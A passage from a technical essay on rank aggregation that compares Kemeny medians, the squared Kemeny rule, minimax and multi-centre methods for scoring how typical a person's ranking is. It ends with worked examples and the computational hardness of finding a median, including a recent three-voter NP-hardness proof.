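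The score also depends on why the options are missing. Suppose the group's ranking is ABCD and someone lists only A and C, in that order. If their opinion of B and D is unknown, the coefficient is +1. But if they were asked for their favourites, they presumably consider B and D worse than C, so their ranking is AC(BD), which is at Kemeny distance 1.5 from ABCD and has a tau-x of 0.5.

### The case for equal weights

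Supporters of the plain count can accept all these examples and still ask how to choose the weights. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's general formula multiplies an element weight for each option, a cost for each neighbouring pair of places, and a dissimilarity for each pair of options. For ten options, someone has to justify 10 + 9 + 45 = 64 numbers. Farnoud and Milenkovic suggest basing the costs on click-through rates for search results and, for votes, on experiments about how people perceive different ranks, but they don't fully study how to choose weights. They also note that readers of a long list may care more about both ends than the middle, in which case the costs shouldn't simply fall from top to bottom.

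The choice of distance can change which of two people is closer to the group. Suppose the group's ranking is ABCD, one person's is BACD, and another's is ADCB, which keeps A first and reverses the rest. The click-based weights below are the drops in click-through rate from each place to the next, using the rates Kumar and Vassilvitskii report for the first four search results: 48.8%, 14.6%, 8.9% and 6.6%.

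| Costs of swapping places 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 | BACD | ADCB | Closer to ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (plain count) | 1 | 3 | BACD |
| 1, 0.9, 0.81 (falling by a tenth) | 1 | 2.52 | BACD |
| 3, 2, 1 (3-wise) | 3 | 4 | BACD |
| 4, 2, 1 (all sets equally likely) | 4 | 4 | equal |
| 0.342, 0.057, 0.023 (clicks) | 0.342 | 0.103 | ADCB |

All four weighted versions give more weight to the top, but which person is closer still depends on the version used, so deciding that the top matters more is not enough to determine a score.

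Small changes to the weights can also change the median. In the 100-voter election, BCA has the smallest average distance to the voters if only two candidates can stand, but ABC has the smallest once the chance that all three stand rises above 2.8%. Baldiga and Green give a similar example about choosing a capital for Tennessee, where 42% of people rank Memphis first and Nashville second, and the other 58% rank Memphis last. The Kemeny ranking puts Nashville first and Memphis last, but if all eleven sets of cities are equally likely, the best ranking puts Memphis first. That ranking matches a random person's choice 52.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the Kemeny ranking. (Baldiga and Green print 51.7% for the Kemeny ranking, but their vote shares give 52.7%.) Although the two rankings differ by only a tenth of a percentage point on this measure, the 26% of people whose own ranking is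 the Kemeny ranking would agree with it in every set and disagree with the Memphis-first ranking in 7 of the 11.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii offer evidence for weights. They compared the order of search results with the order of users' clicks for about 80,000 queries, using both Kendall's distance and the footrule. The correlation between the two measures was 0.960 without weights and 0.978 with weights that fall off logarithmically. The weighted measures also agreed more often about which queries had the worst results. They take the closer agreement as a sign of robustness, since two measures of the same thing ought to agree. But both weighted measures used the same weights, so they would tend to agree even if those weights were wrong.

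Baldiga and Green show that the plain count also assumes that the group will face two options at a time, with every pair equally likely. That assumption is correct if the nine people's delegate will vote on the six pairs one by one. If the delegate will instead pick one option from whatever is still available, the assumption is wrong, and the likely sets of available options are a better basis for the weights than a general sense that the top of the ranking matters more.

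## Groups that are divided: squared distances, worst-off members and several centres

No choice of weights helps when a group splits into two camps that disagree about everything. Suppose six people hold ABCD and five hold DCBA. The majority on each of the six pairs is 6–5 for the order in ABCD, so ABCD is the median. The six people who hold it have a tau of 1 with the median, and the other five have a tau of -1, the lowest possible. If one of the six changed sides, the median would become DCBA and the two camps' scores would swap.

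An outsider whose ranking is BDAC agrees with each camp on three of the six pairs and is therefore at distance 3 from all eleven people.

| Ranking | Total distance | Sum of squared distances | Distance to the worst-off member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 30 | 180 | 6 |
| BDAC | 33 | 99 | 3 |

ABCD has the smaller total distance, but only by 3, and BDAC does far better on the other two measures.

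BDAC is one of six rankings that share the lowest sum of squares. Because ABCD and DCBA are reverses, any ranking at distance x from one is at distance 6 - x from the other. Its total distance is therefore 6x + 5(6 - x) = 30 + x, and its sum of squares is 6x² + 5(6 - x)². As x goes from 0 to 6, the total rises from 30 to 36, while the sum of squares takes the values 180, 131, 104, 99, 116, 155 and 216. The minimum, 99, is at x = 3, and six rankings are at that distance: ADCB, BCDA, BDAC, CADB, CBAD and DABC.

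### Minimizing squared distances

Kemeny's mean picks the ranking with the smallest sum of squared distances. Young and Levenglick rejected it because it can overrule a majority. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, think Young and Levenglick dismissed it too quickly. They agree that a majority should prevail in an election, or when voters are estimating a correct order. But they give the example of a university hiring committee that has to rank applicants without knowing who will accept an offer, where the ranking should perhaps reflect the interests of the whole department and not only those of the majority.

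Their central axiom covers groups that hold only two different rankings. Suppose these disagree on d pairs, and a share s of the group holds the first. The winners must be exactly the rankings that disagree with the first on (1 - s)d pairs and with the second on sd pairs, rounded to whole numbers. In the group of eleven, (5/11) × 6 = 2.73, which rounds to 3. Lederer and colleagues also apply the rule to six hotels, which they ranked by price and by guest reviews. The two rankings disagree on ten pairs. With a weight of 70% on price, the squared rule agrees with the price ranking on seven of the ten, while Kemeny's rule returns the price ranking itself.

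Lederer and colleagues prove that the squared rule is the only one that satisfies this axiom, continuity, and two of Young and Levenglick's conditions, neutrality and consistency. Continuity means that a large enough part of a group can determine the result whatever rankings the rest hold. The proportionality axiom replaces the Condorcet condition, so the choice between the median and the mean depends on which of those two conditions a group should meet.

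A short argument shows where the squares come from. Suppose a rule assigns each member a cost f(d) for a result at distance d from their ranking, and picks the ranking with the lowest total cost. Take a group of 2d people in which one person holds T and the other 2d - 1 hold R, at distance d from T. The lone person's share is 1/(2d), so the result should be half a swap from R. That means R has to tie with a ranking one swap closer to T. R costs f(d), and the other ranking costs f(d - 1) + (2d - 1)f(1). Therefore

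f(d) - f(d - 1) = (2d - 1)f(1).

Under the squared rule, a member's first disagreement with the result adds 1 to the total, and the next ones add 3, 5, 7 and so on, so d disagreements add d². Under Kemeny's rule every disagreement adds 1. The squared rule thus gives more weight to a member who is already far from the result.

That extra weight gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two people hold ABC and one holds BAC. If everyone is honest, ABC has a sum of squares of 1 and wins. If the third person claims to hold BCA, ABC has a sum of 4 and BAC has 3, so the liar's true ranking wins. Kemeny's rule prevents this kind of gain, because under it no lie can move the result from one unique median to another that falls between the honest result and the liar's own ranking, though other lies can still benefit the liar.

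#### What a subgroup can count on

Under Kemeny's rule, a ranking that more than half of the group hold always wins, and a ranking that slightly fewer than half hold can end up completely reversed. Lederer and colleagues prove a smoother guarantee for the squared rule. If D is the largest possible distance between two rankings, then for any subgroup that makes up a share s of the whole group, the average distance to the result is at most

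D / (2√s),

plus a term that becomes negligible as the list of options gets longer.

The proof compares the winner with a random ranking. On a long list, a random ranking is almost always about D/2 from any given member, so its average squared distance to the group is about D²/4. The winner's average squared distance is no larger. Even if the subgroup accounted for all of the winner's squared distance, the subgroup's average squared distance would be at most D²/(4s), so its average distance would be at most the square root of this, D/(2√s).

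For half of the group the limit is 71% of D, and for a quarter it is D itself, which guarantees nothing. So on a long list the squared rule can't completely reverse a ranking that more than a quarter of the group hold. But Lederer and colleagues searched for the worst cases on short lists and found that the rule can reverse a ranking that about 17% of the group hold.

A truly proportional rule would agree with a ranking held by 17% of the group on at least about 17% of the pairs. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) constructs one, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, whose output agrees with every ranking in the group at least in proportion to that ranking's share. A more complicated version extends the guarantee to any group of rankings.

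#### How the two rules compare in simulations

The guarantee covers worst cases, so Lederer and colleagues also tested ordinary ones. They generated 100 groups of 50 people who ranked eight options. In their main test, people and options were random points in a disc, and each person ranked the options by how near they were. For each subgroup size from 1 to 50, they looked for the subgroup whose rankings were, on average, farthest from the result. Kemeny's rule did better for subgroups nearly as large as the whole group, as it must by definition, but only negligibly. For subgroups below 80% of the group, the squared rule did better on average, and the gap was largest for the smallest subgroups.

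They also simulated divided groups, with 200 rankings of ten options. They drew 55% of the rankings from a Mallows model centered on one ranking and 45% from one centered on its reverse. When the two camps were equally scattered, Kemeny's rule returned the center of the larger camp and the squared rule returned a ranking between the two centers. When the smaller camp was much more tightly clustered, Kemeny's rule returned the center of the smaller camp.

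This happens because the median follows the majority on each pair, and the members of a scattered camp split their votes. Suppose 60% of the larger camp put A above B, and 95% of the smaller camp put B above A. Then A has 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 35% of the votes, and B wins. So the median of a divided group doesn't reliably represent even the larger camp.

In groups without sharp divisions, the two rules mostly agree. Lederer and colleagues found that the rules chose similar rankings for data from 42 people who had ranked breakfast foods. In the nine-person example, both choose ABCD, whose sum of squares is 13, compared with 16 for BACD and ABDC. In the worst case, the two chosen rankings can differ on all pairs but one. Even then, the median's sum of squares is at most twice the smallest possible. The group of eleven comes close to that limit, since the median's sum is 180 and the smallest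 possible is 99.

### Spread and the worst-off member

The sum of squares mixes two things that we might want to look at separately. For any ranking,

average squared distance = (average distance)² + (standard deviation of the distances)².

A ranking can do well by being close to the members on average or by being about equally far from all of them. Contucci, Panizzi and colleagues (2014), in *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem*, propose plotting every ranking by its average distance from the members and the standard deviation of those distances. They keep a ranking only if every ranking that beats it on one measure does worse on the other, and leave the choice among these to the decision-maker.

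Contucci and colleagues' first example is a group split equally between ABCD and DCBA. All 24 rankings have an average distance of 3 from the group's rankings, so Kemeny's rule can't choose among them. The standard deviation of those distances is 3 for ABCD and DCBA but 0 for the six rankings halfway between, so it can be used to choose. If a few more people from one camp happen to vote, that camp's ranking becomes the median. They compare this to deciding by a coin toss. The six halfway rankings have a standard deviation of 0 whichever camp has more voters.

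They then turned 24,921 people's ratings of five jokes into rankings and analysed them. They use Kemeny and Snell's doubled scale, so the figures below are half of theirs.

| Ranking | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EDCBA, from three common voting methods | 4.31 | 2.06 |
| DEBAC | 4.37 | 1.83 |
| (DE)(ABC) | 4.33 | 1.68 |
| (ABCDE), all tied | 4.91 | 0.32 |

Compared with EDCBA, DEBAC lowers the standard deviation by 11% and raises the average distance by only 1.4%, which looks like a good trade. The increase in distance isn't noise, because with so many voters the sampling error of an average distance is only about 0.013. The voters also agree very little with one another. A random ranking of five jokes has an average distance of 5 from any group, and even the rankings nearest to these voters do only slightly better than that.

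The last row of the table shows the weakness of aiming for equal distances. A ranking that ties every item is almost equally far from everyone, because it places no item above another. Contucci and colleagues warn that their criterion tends to favour ties, and they apply it only to rankings whose average distance is already low.

The same problem affects the compromise in the group of eleven. Like BDAC, a ranking that ties A, B, C and D is at distance 3 from every member, so both have a total distance of 33, a sum of squares of 99 and a largest distance of 3. The outsider's ranking, BDAC, agrees with each member's on half of the pairs, as a random ranking would on average. It was the best compromise because it is equally far from everyone, but no member would recognize it as a version of their own ranking.

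#### The smallest possible maximum

The minimax rule, or egalitarian Kemeny rule, chooses a ranking that minimizes the distance to the member furthest from it. Unlike the other two rules, it ignores how many people hold each ranking. The Kendall-tau center problem, as Madarasi calls it, is to check whether some ranking lies within a given distance of every member. The table shows how far each rule's result is from ABCD when some members of a group of eleven hold ABCD and the rest hold DCBA.

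| Members with ABCD and DCBA | Kemeny's rule | Squared rule | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With minimax, one dissenter has as much influence as five, even in a group of a thousand. That suits a decision that needs everyone's consent, but it is a poor basis for scoring people, because a single prank ballot could change everyone's distance to the group's ranking. Under the squared rule, a lone opposite ranking can change the result only if it has at least a twelfth of the votes (half a swap divided by the six swaps between opposite rankings).

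### When the minority is wrong

The best reason to prefer the median is that it resists stray rankings. Statisticians measure this resistance with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data whose corruption can move a summary arbitrarily far. Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025), in *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces*, prove that the median's breakdown point is at least one half under any metric. If the distances are squared and the space is unbounded, corrupting one item is enough to move the summary arbitrarily far.

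Distances between rankings of a fixed list are bounded, so a breakdown point says little about them. A single opposite ranking among 21 otherwise identical rankings of seven options moves the mean by one swap out of a possible 21. A second result by Nienkötter and colleagues is more useful. If k people join a group of n, with k smaller than n, the median moves by at most

2K / (n - k),

where K is the Kemeny score of the original group. It doesn't matter how extreme the newcomers are.

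To see why, suppose the median moves by a distance x. By the triangle inequality, the newcomers' total distance falls by at most kx. Each original member's distance rises by at least x minus twice their old distance, so the original members' total rises by at least nx - 2K. The move can lower the overall total only if kx is at least nx - 2K, which requires x ≤ 2K/(n - k).

For the nine-person group, K is 9, so one newcomer can move the median by at most 18/8, so at most two swaps. A newcomer with DCBA moves it that far, because A against B and C against D become ties, and BADC, two swaps from ABCD, joins the medians. In the divided group of eleven, K is 30, and the bound is 60/10 = 6, the largest possible distance. A newcomer with DCBA makes the camps equal, and all 24 rankings then have the same total. The median is therefore robust when most of the group agrees and a few people are far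 away, but not when the group is split almost evenly. The mean is steadier in that case, since it stays halfway between the camps when they go from 6–5 to 6–6, or even to 5–6.

Nienkötter and colleagues also ran a simulation with 21 rankings of seven options, made by adding random swaps to one starting ranking. They replaced some of these with outliers, made in the same way from a second starting ranking far from the first, and repeated this 20 times for each number of outliers. With up to eight outliers, the median usually did not change. The mean moved further from its original position with each added outlier, at a roughly constant rate.

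They count this movement as error, which is right if the eight outliers are mistakes or fakes. But the outliers cluster around their own ranking, as a minority with a shared opinion would, and they make up 38% of the group (eight of 21). Lederer and colleagues' axiom requires the result to shift steadily in proportion to a camp's size. The simulation can't settle which rule is better, because the two sides agree about what happens and disagree about whether those eight people should have a say. The median's insensitivity to a distant minority is an advantage if members are estimating something with a correct answer and most of them are competent. If they are expressing preferences, it means that 38% of the group had no effect on the result.

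An example with five options in Lederer and colleagues' paper shows that the median depends only on which side of it people are on, while the mean also depends on how far away they are. Thirty percent of the people hold ABCDE, 30% hold BCADE, 10% hold BCDEA and 30% hold EDCBA. These rankings lie along a single path from ABCDE to its reverse, at steps 0, 2, 4 and 10, so the Kemeny ranking is that of the middle person, BCADE at step 2. The average position is step 4, and the squared rule picks BCDEA. If the 30% at the far end held BCDEA instead, the median would still be BCADE, but the average position would fall to 2.2 and both rules would pick BCADE.

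### Using more than one center

Both rules summarize a divided group with one ranking, and perhaps no single ranking does that well. Six people with ABCD and five with DCBA are easy to describe with two rankings and their shares. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* generalizes the median to several rankings. The k-Kemeny rankings are the k rankings that minimize the total distance when each member's distance is measured to the nearest one. With k = 1 this is the ordinary median. For the group of eleven, the smallest total falls from 30 with one ranking to 0 with two.

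The paper's polarization index is that drop divided by the largest total that any group of the same size could have with one center. The index is 1 for a group split equally between two opposite rankings, 0 for a unanimous group and 30/33 = 0.91 for the group of eleven. The agreement index can't distinguish two equal opposite camps from people spread evenly over all possible rankings, because it is 0 for both. The polarization index is 0.23 for an even spread over rankings of eight options.

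In the nine-person group, a second center lowers the total only from 9 to 5. The total can't be lower than 5 because no ranking is held by more than two people, which leaves at least five people at distance 1 or more from both centers. The index is 4/27 (0.15), whereas people spread evenly over all 24 rankings of four options would have an index of at least 0.39. The nine people therefore show no sign of separate camps, and ABCD is a reasonable summary of their views.

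The centers need not be rankings that anyone holds. If they must be, so that the group can send k of its members as delegates, the best choice has a total distance at most twice that of the best k rankings overall. The paper proves this for any k, extending Endriss and Grandi's bound for a single representative. But k-Kemeny centers have no weights, so a group of ten people with ABCD and one with DCBA has the same two centers as the group of eleven above. If each center had one delegate with one vote, the lone dissenter would have half the power.

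Clémençon and Irurozki include the weights. They divide the possible rankings into cells, find the median of the members in each cell, and weight each median by the share of the group in its cell. They call the result a consensus ranking distribution. For the group of eleven, it is ABCD with a weight of 6/11 and DCBA with a weight of 5/11, which describes the group completely. They measure the loss from a summary as the average distance people's rankings would have to move to match it. This loss is never more than the members' average distance to the median of their own cell.

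Their algorithm, called COAST, finds the cells as follows:

1. Start with all the members in one cell.
2. Split the cell by one pair of options, with those who put A above B on one side and those who put B above A on the other. Choose the pair that leaves the least variation within the two new cells, where variation is half the average distance between two randomly drawn members.
3. Repeat this for each cell until the variation in every cell is below a chosen threshold.
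4. Compute the median of each cell.

In the divided group, one split on any of the six pairs separates the camps perfectly and lowers the variation from 1.49 to 0. In the nine-person group, a split on A and B lowers it from 0.59 to 0.33. Splitting never increases the variation and usually lowers it, even when there are no real camps. With enough splits, every different ranking has its own cell. The number of cells therefore needs a separate justification. Clémençon and Irurozki look for the point where further splits stop helping much. They tested this on rankings of 50 options from eight tightly clustered Mallows models, and the improvement levelled off at the right number of cells. Camps in real groups may be looser and harder to count.

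Splitting by single pairs can also put people in the wrong subgroup. If the algorithm divides a group by the order of A and B, someone who ranks BACD is placed with those who rank DCBA, from whom they differ on five pairs, rather than with those who rank ABCD, from whom they differ on one. Choosing the best pair makes this less common but doesn't rule it out. The k-Kemeny approach avoids it by assigning each person to the nearest center.

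### An individual's score with two centers

With two centers, the obvious score is a person's distance to the nearer one. The table compares it with the other scores for the group of eleven, all expressed as Kendall's tau.

| Score | Six with ABCD | Five with DCBA | Outsider with BDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau with the median | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| Average tau with the members | 0.09 | -0.09 | 0 |
| Tau with a squared-rule ranking | 0 | 0 | from -1 to 1 |
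| Tau with the nearer of two centers | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third row has a range because the squared rule leaves six rankings tied, and two of them, BDAC and CADB, are exact reverses. The outsider would have a perfect score against one and the worst possible score against the other. The squared rule therefore gives no usable reference for scoring people here, though it may be a fair way to make a decision for a divided group.

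In the last row, the five are as typical as the six, and the outsider has the lowest possible score because every ranking of four options is within distance 3 of ABCD or DCBA. The outsider's ranking is the best compromise but also the least like anyone else's. The outsider is the best representative if the group wants a mediator, and the worst if it wants a spokesperson for one of its camps.

Unlike distance to the median, the nearest-center score measures how typical someone is of one camp, whatever the camp's size. A person who matches a center with a 5% share gets the same score as one who matches a center with a 95% share, so the score should be reported with the camp's share. Adding centers also raises the score by chance. With two opposite centers instead of one, a random ranking of four options is twice as likely to be within distance 1 of a center, and its average tau with the nearer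 center is 0.39 instead of 0. With enough centers everyone scores 1, so scores are comparable only if the number of centers is the same.

Clémençon and Irurozki use a similar local score to detect unusual rankings. They compute a ranking's depth among the members of its own cell, so that belonging to a minority camp doesn't by itself make someone an outlier. Using data from four clusters, they tested eight more rankings, four ordinary and four outliers. The gap in depth between the two kinds widened with each split until the number of cells was right.

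A single number still hides how someone relates to the other camp. Two numbers recover this. If the centers are M and N, a person's distances to them always satisfy

d(R,M) + d(R,N) = d(M,N) + 2 × (the pairs on which R goes against both centers).

Each pair on which the two centers disagree adds 1 to the sum of a person's distances to them, whichever way the person ranks it. A pair on which the centers agree adds 2 if the person disagrees and 0 otherwise. For example, the centers ABCD and BADC disagree on two pairs, and someone who holds ACBD is at distances 1 and 3 from them. The disputed pairs account for 2 of the total of 4, and the other 2 comes from the one shared judgement this person rejects, that B is better than C. On both disputed pairs, they agree with ABCD.

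Someone who holds BACD is also at distance 1 from ABCD, but they are at distance 1 from BADC too. They accept everything the camps agree on and side with each camp once. Both people are at distance 1 from the nearer center, so only the distance to the other center shows that one is between the camps and the other is outside them.

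## Several median rankings, and the cost of finding one

A divided group may need several centers to represent it. Several rankings can also tie as a group's best single center, and a person's distance to the median can then depend on which one is used.

The three people who hold ABC, BCA and CAB are the smallest example of a group with several medians and no tied pair. As the first section showed, all three of their rankings are medians. An outsider who holds ACB is at distance 1 from ABC, 3 from BCA and 1 from CAB. Their score could be the smallest of these distances, the largest, or the average. It could instead be the Kemeny distance to the majority relation, which adds 1 for each majority the person goes against and 1/2 for each tied pair.

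| Score | Each member | Outsider with ACB |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest median | 0 | 1 |
| Distance to the farthest median | 2 | 3 |
| Average distance to the medians | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Distance to the majority relation | 1 | 2 |

Measuring to the nearest median gives the most generous score. All three members score perfectly, although any two of them disagree on two of the three pairs. Being near a median also gets easier as the number of medians grows. Measuring to the farthest median gives the harshest score and is just as arbitrary. Reporting both distances as a range is more useful. If one person holds ABCD and another holds DCBA, all 24 rankings are medians, and everyone is at distance 0 from one median and 6 from another, a range wide enough to show that the group has no center.

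The average distance to the medians suits options that have a true order. Under the Mallows model, all medians make the members' rankings equally probable, so if the true ranking is one of the medians, the average is the person's expected number of errors. The average is less suitable for preferences, because it is lower for rankings in the middle of the set. If a group's two members hold ABC and BCA, the medians are ABC, BAC and BCA. Someone with BAC has an average distance of 0.67 to the medians, and someone with ABC or BCA has 1, although all three rankings have the same total distance to the group.

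Comparing people with the majority relation avoids this. When there are ties but no cycles, every median agrees with all the strict majorities, so all medians get the same score (1 in this example). This score is also the only one of the four that doesn't require finding a median. But nobody can get a perfect score in a group with a cycle, so you have to report the best possible score alongside it. For preferences, that is a smaller problem than choosing among medians arbitrarily.

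### How many medians to expect

Muravyov (2013), in *Ordinal measurement, preference aggregation and interlaboratory comparisons*, generated 3,600 groups of 4 to 15 random rankings of 10, 15 or 20 options and found every median of each group. Most groups had between 2 and 100 medians. Nearly 10% had several hundred, and about 5% had close to a million or more. The largest number was 11,279,826, for a group of four rankings of 20 options.

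Tied majorities explain much of this. When four people rank at random, each pair of options splits 2–2 with probability 6/16, so about 71 of the 190 pairs among 20 options are tied. One of Muravyov's groups of four had 447,614 medians even though its majorities had no cycle. Majorities can't tie when an odd number of people rank without ties, but they can still form cycles, and one group of five people with ten options had four medians.

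Random rankings are close to the worst case, because people who rank at random agree only by chance. Some kinds of agreement guarantee a single median. De, Mittal and colleagues (2023) note in *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* that an odd-sized group has a single median if its preferences are single-crossing, meaning that the members can stand in a line so that, for every pair of options, everyone who prefers one stands on one side of everyone who prefers the other. The person in the middle is then in the majority on every pair, so their ranking is the median. Single-peaked preferences, where each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favorite along a shared scale, also give an odd-sized group a single median.

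A long list of medians matters less if they are nearly the same. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, give an example with four people and eight options:

- CGADBEHF
- BEHACDGF
- CFHGDABE
- EBHCAGDF

This group has eight medians. All of them put B, E and H in that order, then A and G, then D, then F. They differ only in whether A or G comes first and where C fits among B, E and H. Those differences involve 4 of the 28 pairs, so each person's distance can vary by at most 4 from one median to another. The four people, in the order listed, are at distances of 9 to 13, 2 to 6, 15 to 19 and 1 to 5. Whichever median is used, the fourth person is the closest, followed by the second, the first and the third.

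### Leaving out the person being scored

The first section suggested comparing each member with the median of the others, but the others may have several medians. In the nine-person group, the person who holds ACBD is at distance 1 from the median, ABCD. The other eight people split 4–4 on A against B and on C against D, and are unanimous on the other four pairs. They therefore have four medians, ABCD, BACD, ABDC and BADC, at distances 1, 2, 2 and 3 from ACBD.

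| Ranking | Distance with own vote | Medians of the other eight | Distances to them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0 | ABCD, BACD, ABDC, BADC | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 |
| BACD | 1 | ABCD, ABDC | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| ABDC | 1 | ABCD, BACD | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| BADC | 2 | ABCD | 2 | 2 |
| ACBD | 1 | ABCD, BACD, ABDC, BADC | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |

When the median includes each person's own ranking, the person who ranked ACBD is as close to it as the people who ranked BACD and ABDC. If each person is instead compared with a median that leaves out their own ranking, the person who ranked ACBD is as close as the people who ranked BADC. Leaving out each person's own ranking lowers the average tau across the nine people from 0.67 to 0.48.

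A person's own vote should be left out of the group ranking they are compared with, because including it inflates their agreement. Suppose nine people each order two options by tossing a coin. For any one of them, the other eight split 4–4 with probability 70/256, or 27%, and that person's vote then decides the majority. Otherwise they agree with the majority half the time. Each person therefore agrees with the majority 64% of the time, even though the orderings are random. If the person's vote is left out and a tie counts as half an agreement, the figure is exactly 50%, so scores can be compared with what chance would produce.

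There are several costs:

- People with different rankings may be compared with different medians, so the group can't publish one ranking and let everyone check their own score.
- An odd-sized group becomes even-sized when one person leaves, which makes ties and multiple medians more common.
- Someone has to find a median for each different ranking in the group, five in this case, instead of one.
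- The scores tend to be too low, because removing a person always shifts the margins against them by one vote.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they estimate how well the best possible model could match brain data from several people. The method in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* fits the data once with everyone included, which overestimates the match, and again with each person left out in turn, which underestimates it. The two estimates are the upper and lower bounds. Rankings could be handled the same way, by reporting the distance for the person with ACBD as "1 to 2" instead of choosing one number.

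For many groups, none of this is necessary. Removing one person changes each margin by one, so if the majorities have no cycle and every margin is at least 2, the median stays the same whoever leaves. The nine-person group is sensitive because it has two 5–4 majorities. For average distance to the members, leaving a person out only means dividing by 8 instead of 9.

### Cheap scores and an expensive median

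Most of the calculations are easy. The distance between two rankings of m options takes at most m(m-1)/2 comparisons, which is 124,750 for 500 options. Average distance to the members is also easy to compute. We count once how many members prefer each option in each pair, then sum over the pairs to get each person's total distance. Distance to the majority relation uses the same counts.

Finding a median is also easy when the majorities have no ties or cycles, because ordering the options by their number of majority wins gives the median. Cycles make it hard. By the margin identity, a median is a ranking that goes against majorities with the smallest possible total margin. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair, this means finding the set of arrows with the smallest total margin that we can reverse so that no cycle remains. Twenty options have about 2.4 quintillion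 possible rankings, and with every known method, the work grows rapidly with the number of options in at least some cases.

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, where "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem whose own solutions are quick to check is NP-complete. Deciding whether some ranking has a total distance of at most a given number is NP-complete, because it is also NP-hard and a proposed ranking can be checked by adding up its distances. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast method.

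The proof relies on the fact that almost any pattern of majorities can come from some group. Margins only have to be all odd or all even. A hard problem about arrows and cycles can therefore always be turned into a group's rankings, but the group may need many members. The next step was to find out how few members are enough, and Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, traces the answers:

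| Members | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Easy, because both members' rankings are medians |
| 4, 6, 8 and so on | NP-hard (Dwork, Kumar, Naor and Sivakumar, 2001) |
| 7, 9, 11 and so on | NP-hard (Bachmeier and colleagues, 2019) |
| 3 and 5 | Open until 2026 |

Even numbers of members were easier to settle because they allow ties, so a pair of options can have no arrow between them. With an odd number, every pair has a winner, which leaves much less freedom in building a hard example. Each result also holds with two more members, because adding one person with any ranking and another with its reverse changes no margin and so leaves the medians the same.

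Deciding whether a given option comes first in some median is harder still. In 2005, Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel showed that this problem is complete for "parallel access to NP", the class of problems a computer could solve quickly if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the correct answers at once.

Deciding whether a given ranking is a median is also hard. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) that the problem is coNP-complete. Finding a better ranking proves that a ranking is not a median, but no known method always gives a short proof that a ranking is a median. A person is at distance 0 from the nearest median exactly when their own ranking is a median, so deciding whether someone has a perfect score on this measure is also hard in general.

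### Three rankings are enough

Peters proved that finding a median ranking is NP-hard for three members, and therefore for five. The proof shows that a fast method for finding a median of three rankings would also give a fast method for MAX CUT, a well-known NP-complete problem. In MAX CUT, we are given points, some of them joined by lines, and have to split the points into a left side and a right side so that as many lines as possible run between the sides.

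The proof represents each point by six options, A to F, which three people rank AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF. They split 2–1 on every pair. The majorities follow alphabetical order except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. They contain three cycles that have no pair in common: one among A, B and D, one among B, C and E, and one among C, D and F. Any ranking must go against at least one majority in each cycle, so at least three in all. Only two rankings, ABCDEF and DAEBFC, go against exactly three.

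These three people therefore have two medians, which disagree on 6 of the 15 pairs. Peters uses the choice between them to place a point. The point goes on the left side if the median ranks its options ABCDEF, and on the right if it ranks them DAEBFC.

The rest of the construction makes the best setting of the switches a maximum cut:

1. Replace each of the six options by a large block of M options, so that any further mistake within a point's six blocks, or in the order of the points, costs more than it could save anywhere else.
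2. For each line, add two more options. The first has a cheap place in the ranking if at least one end of the line is on the left, and the second has one if at least one end is on the right.
3. If the line runs between the sides, both of its options get their cheap places. If it doesn't, one of them causes M extra disagreements.

The median's total then equals a fixed number, minus M for each line between the sides, plus a remainder smaller than M. Minimizing the total therefore maximizes the number of those lines.

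Three rankings are enough to produce all these majorities because two people list the points from first to last and the third lists them from last to first. When one of a line's options must beat some of a point's blocks and lose to others, one person ranks it above all six blocks and another ranks it below them, so the third person's ranking decides which blocks beat it. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the reduction, and Peters simplified it and checked it in Lean, a computer proof checker.

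Madarasi proved the same result independently, also using MAX CUT, and extended it to other questions. Deciding whether a given ranking is a median is still coNP-complete with three rankings. Deciding whether a given option can come first, or whether every median puts one given option above another, is as hard as the 2005 problem.

Madarasi also showed that the first section's condition for a single median, a majority of more than two thirds on every pair, is the exact boundary between easy and hard cases. If the guaranteed majority is two thirds or less, the problem is NP-complete. With four people, for example, the median is easy to find if every pair splits at least 3–1, but hard to find in general if some pairs can split 2–2.

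Peters notes that finding a center is now also known to be hard for groups of three under two other rules, the squared Kemeny rule and the egalitarian Kemeny rule.

### Finding the median anyway

These results concern the worst cases as the number of options grows. Finding the median of a thousand people's rankings of ten options is still quick, because once the pairs are counted, the search uses only those counts.

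A method that handles about 20 options works with sets of options instead of rankings. For each set, it finds the cheapest way to order those options among themselves, by trying each of them in last place and reusing the best order of the others. The group of seven in which three people hold ABC, two BCA and two CAB shows the steps. The best order of A and B costs 2 disagreements, of B and C also 2, and of A and C 3. Then:

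- With C last, the cost is 2 for A and B, plus 4 people who prefer C to A and 2 who prefer C to B, or 8.
- With A last, it is 2 + 5 + 3 = 10.
- With B last, it is 3 + 2 + 5 = 10.

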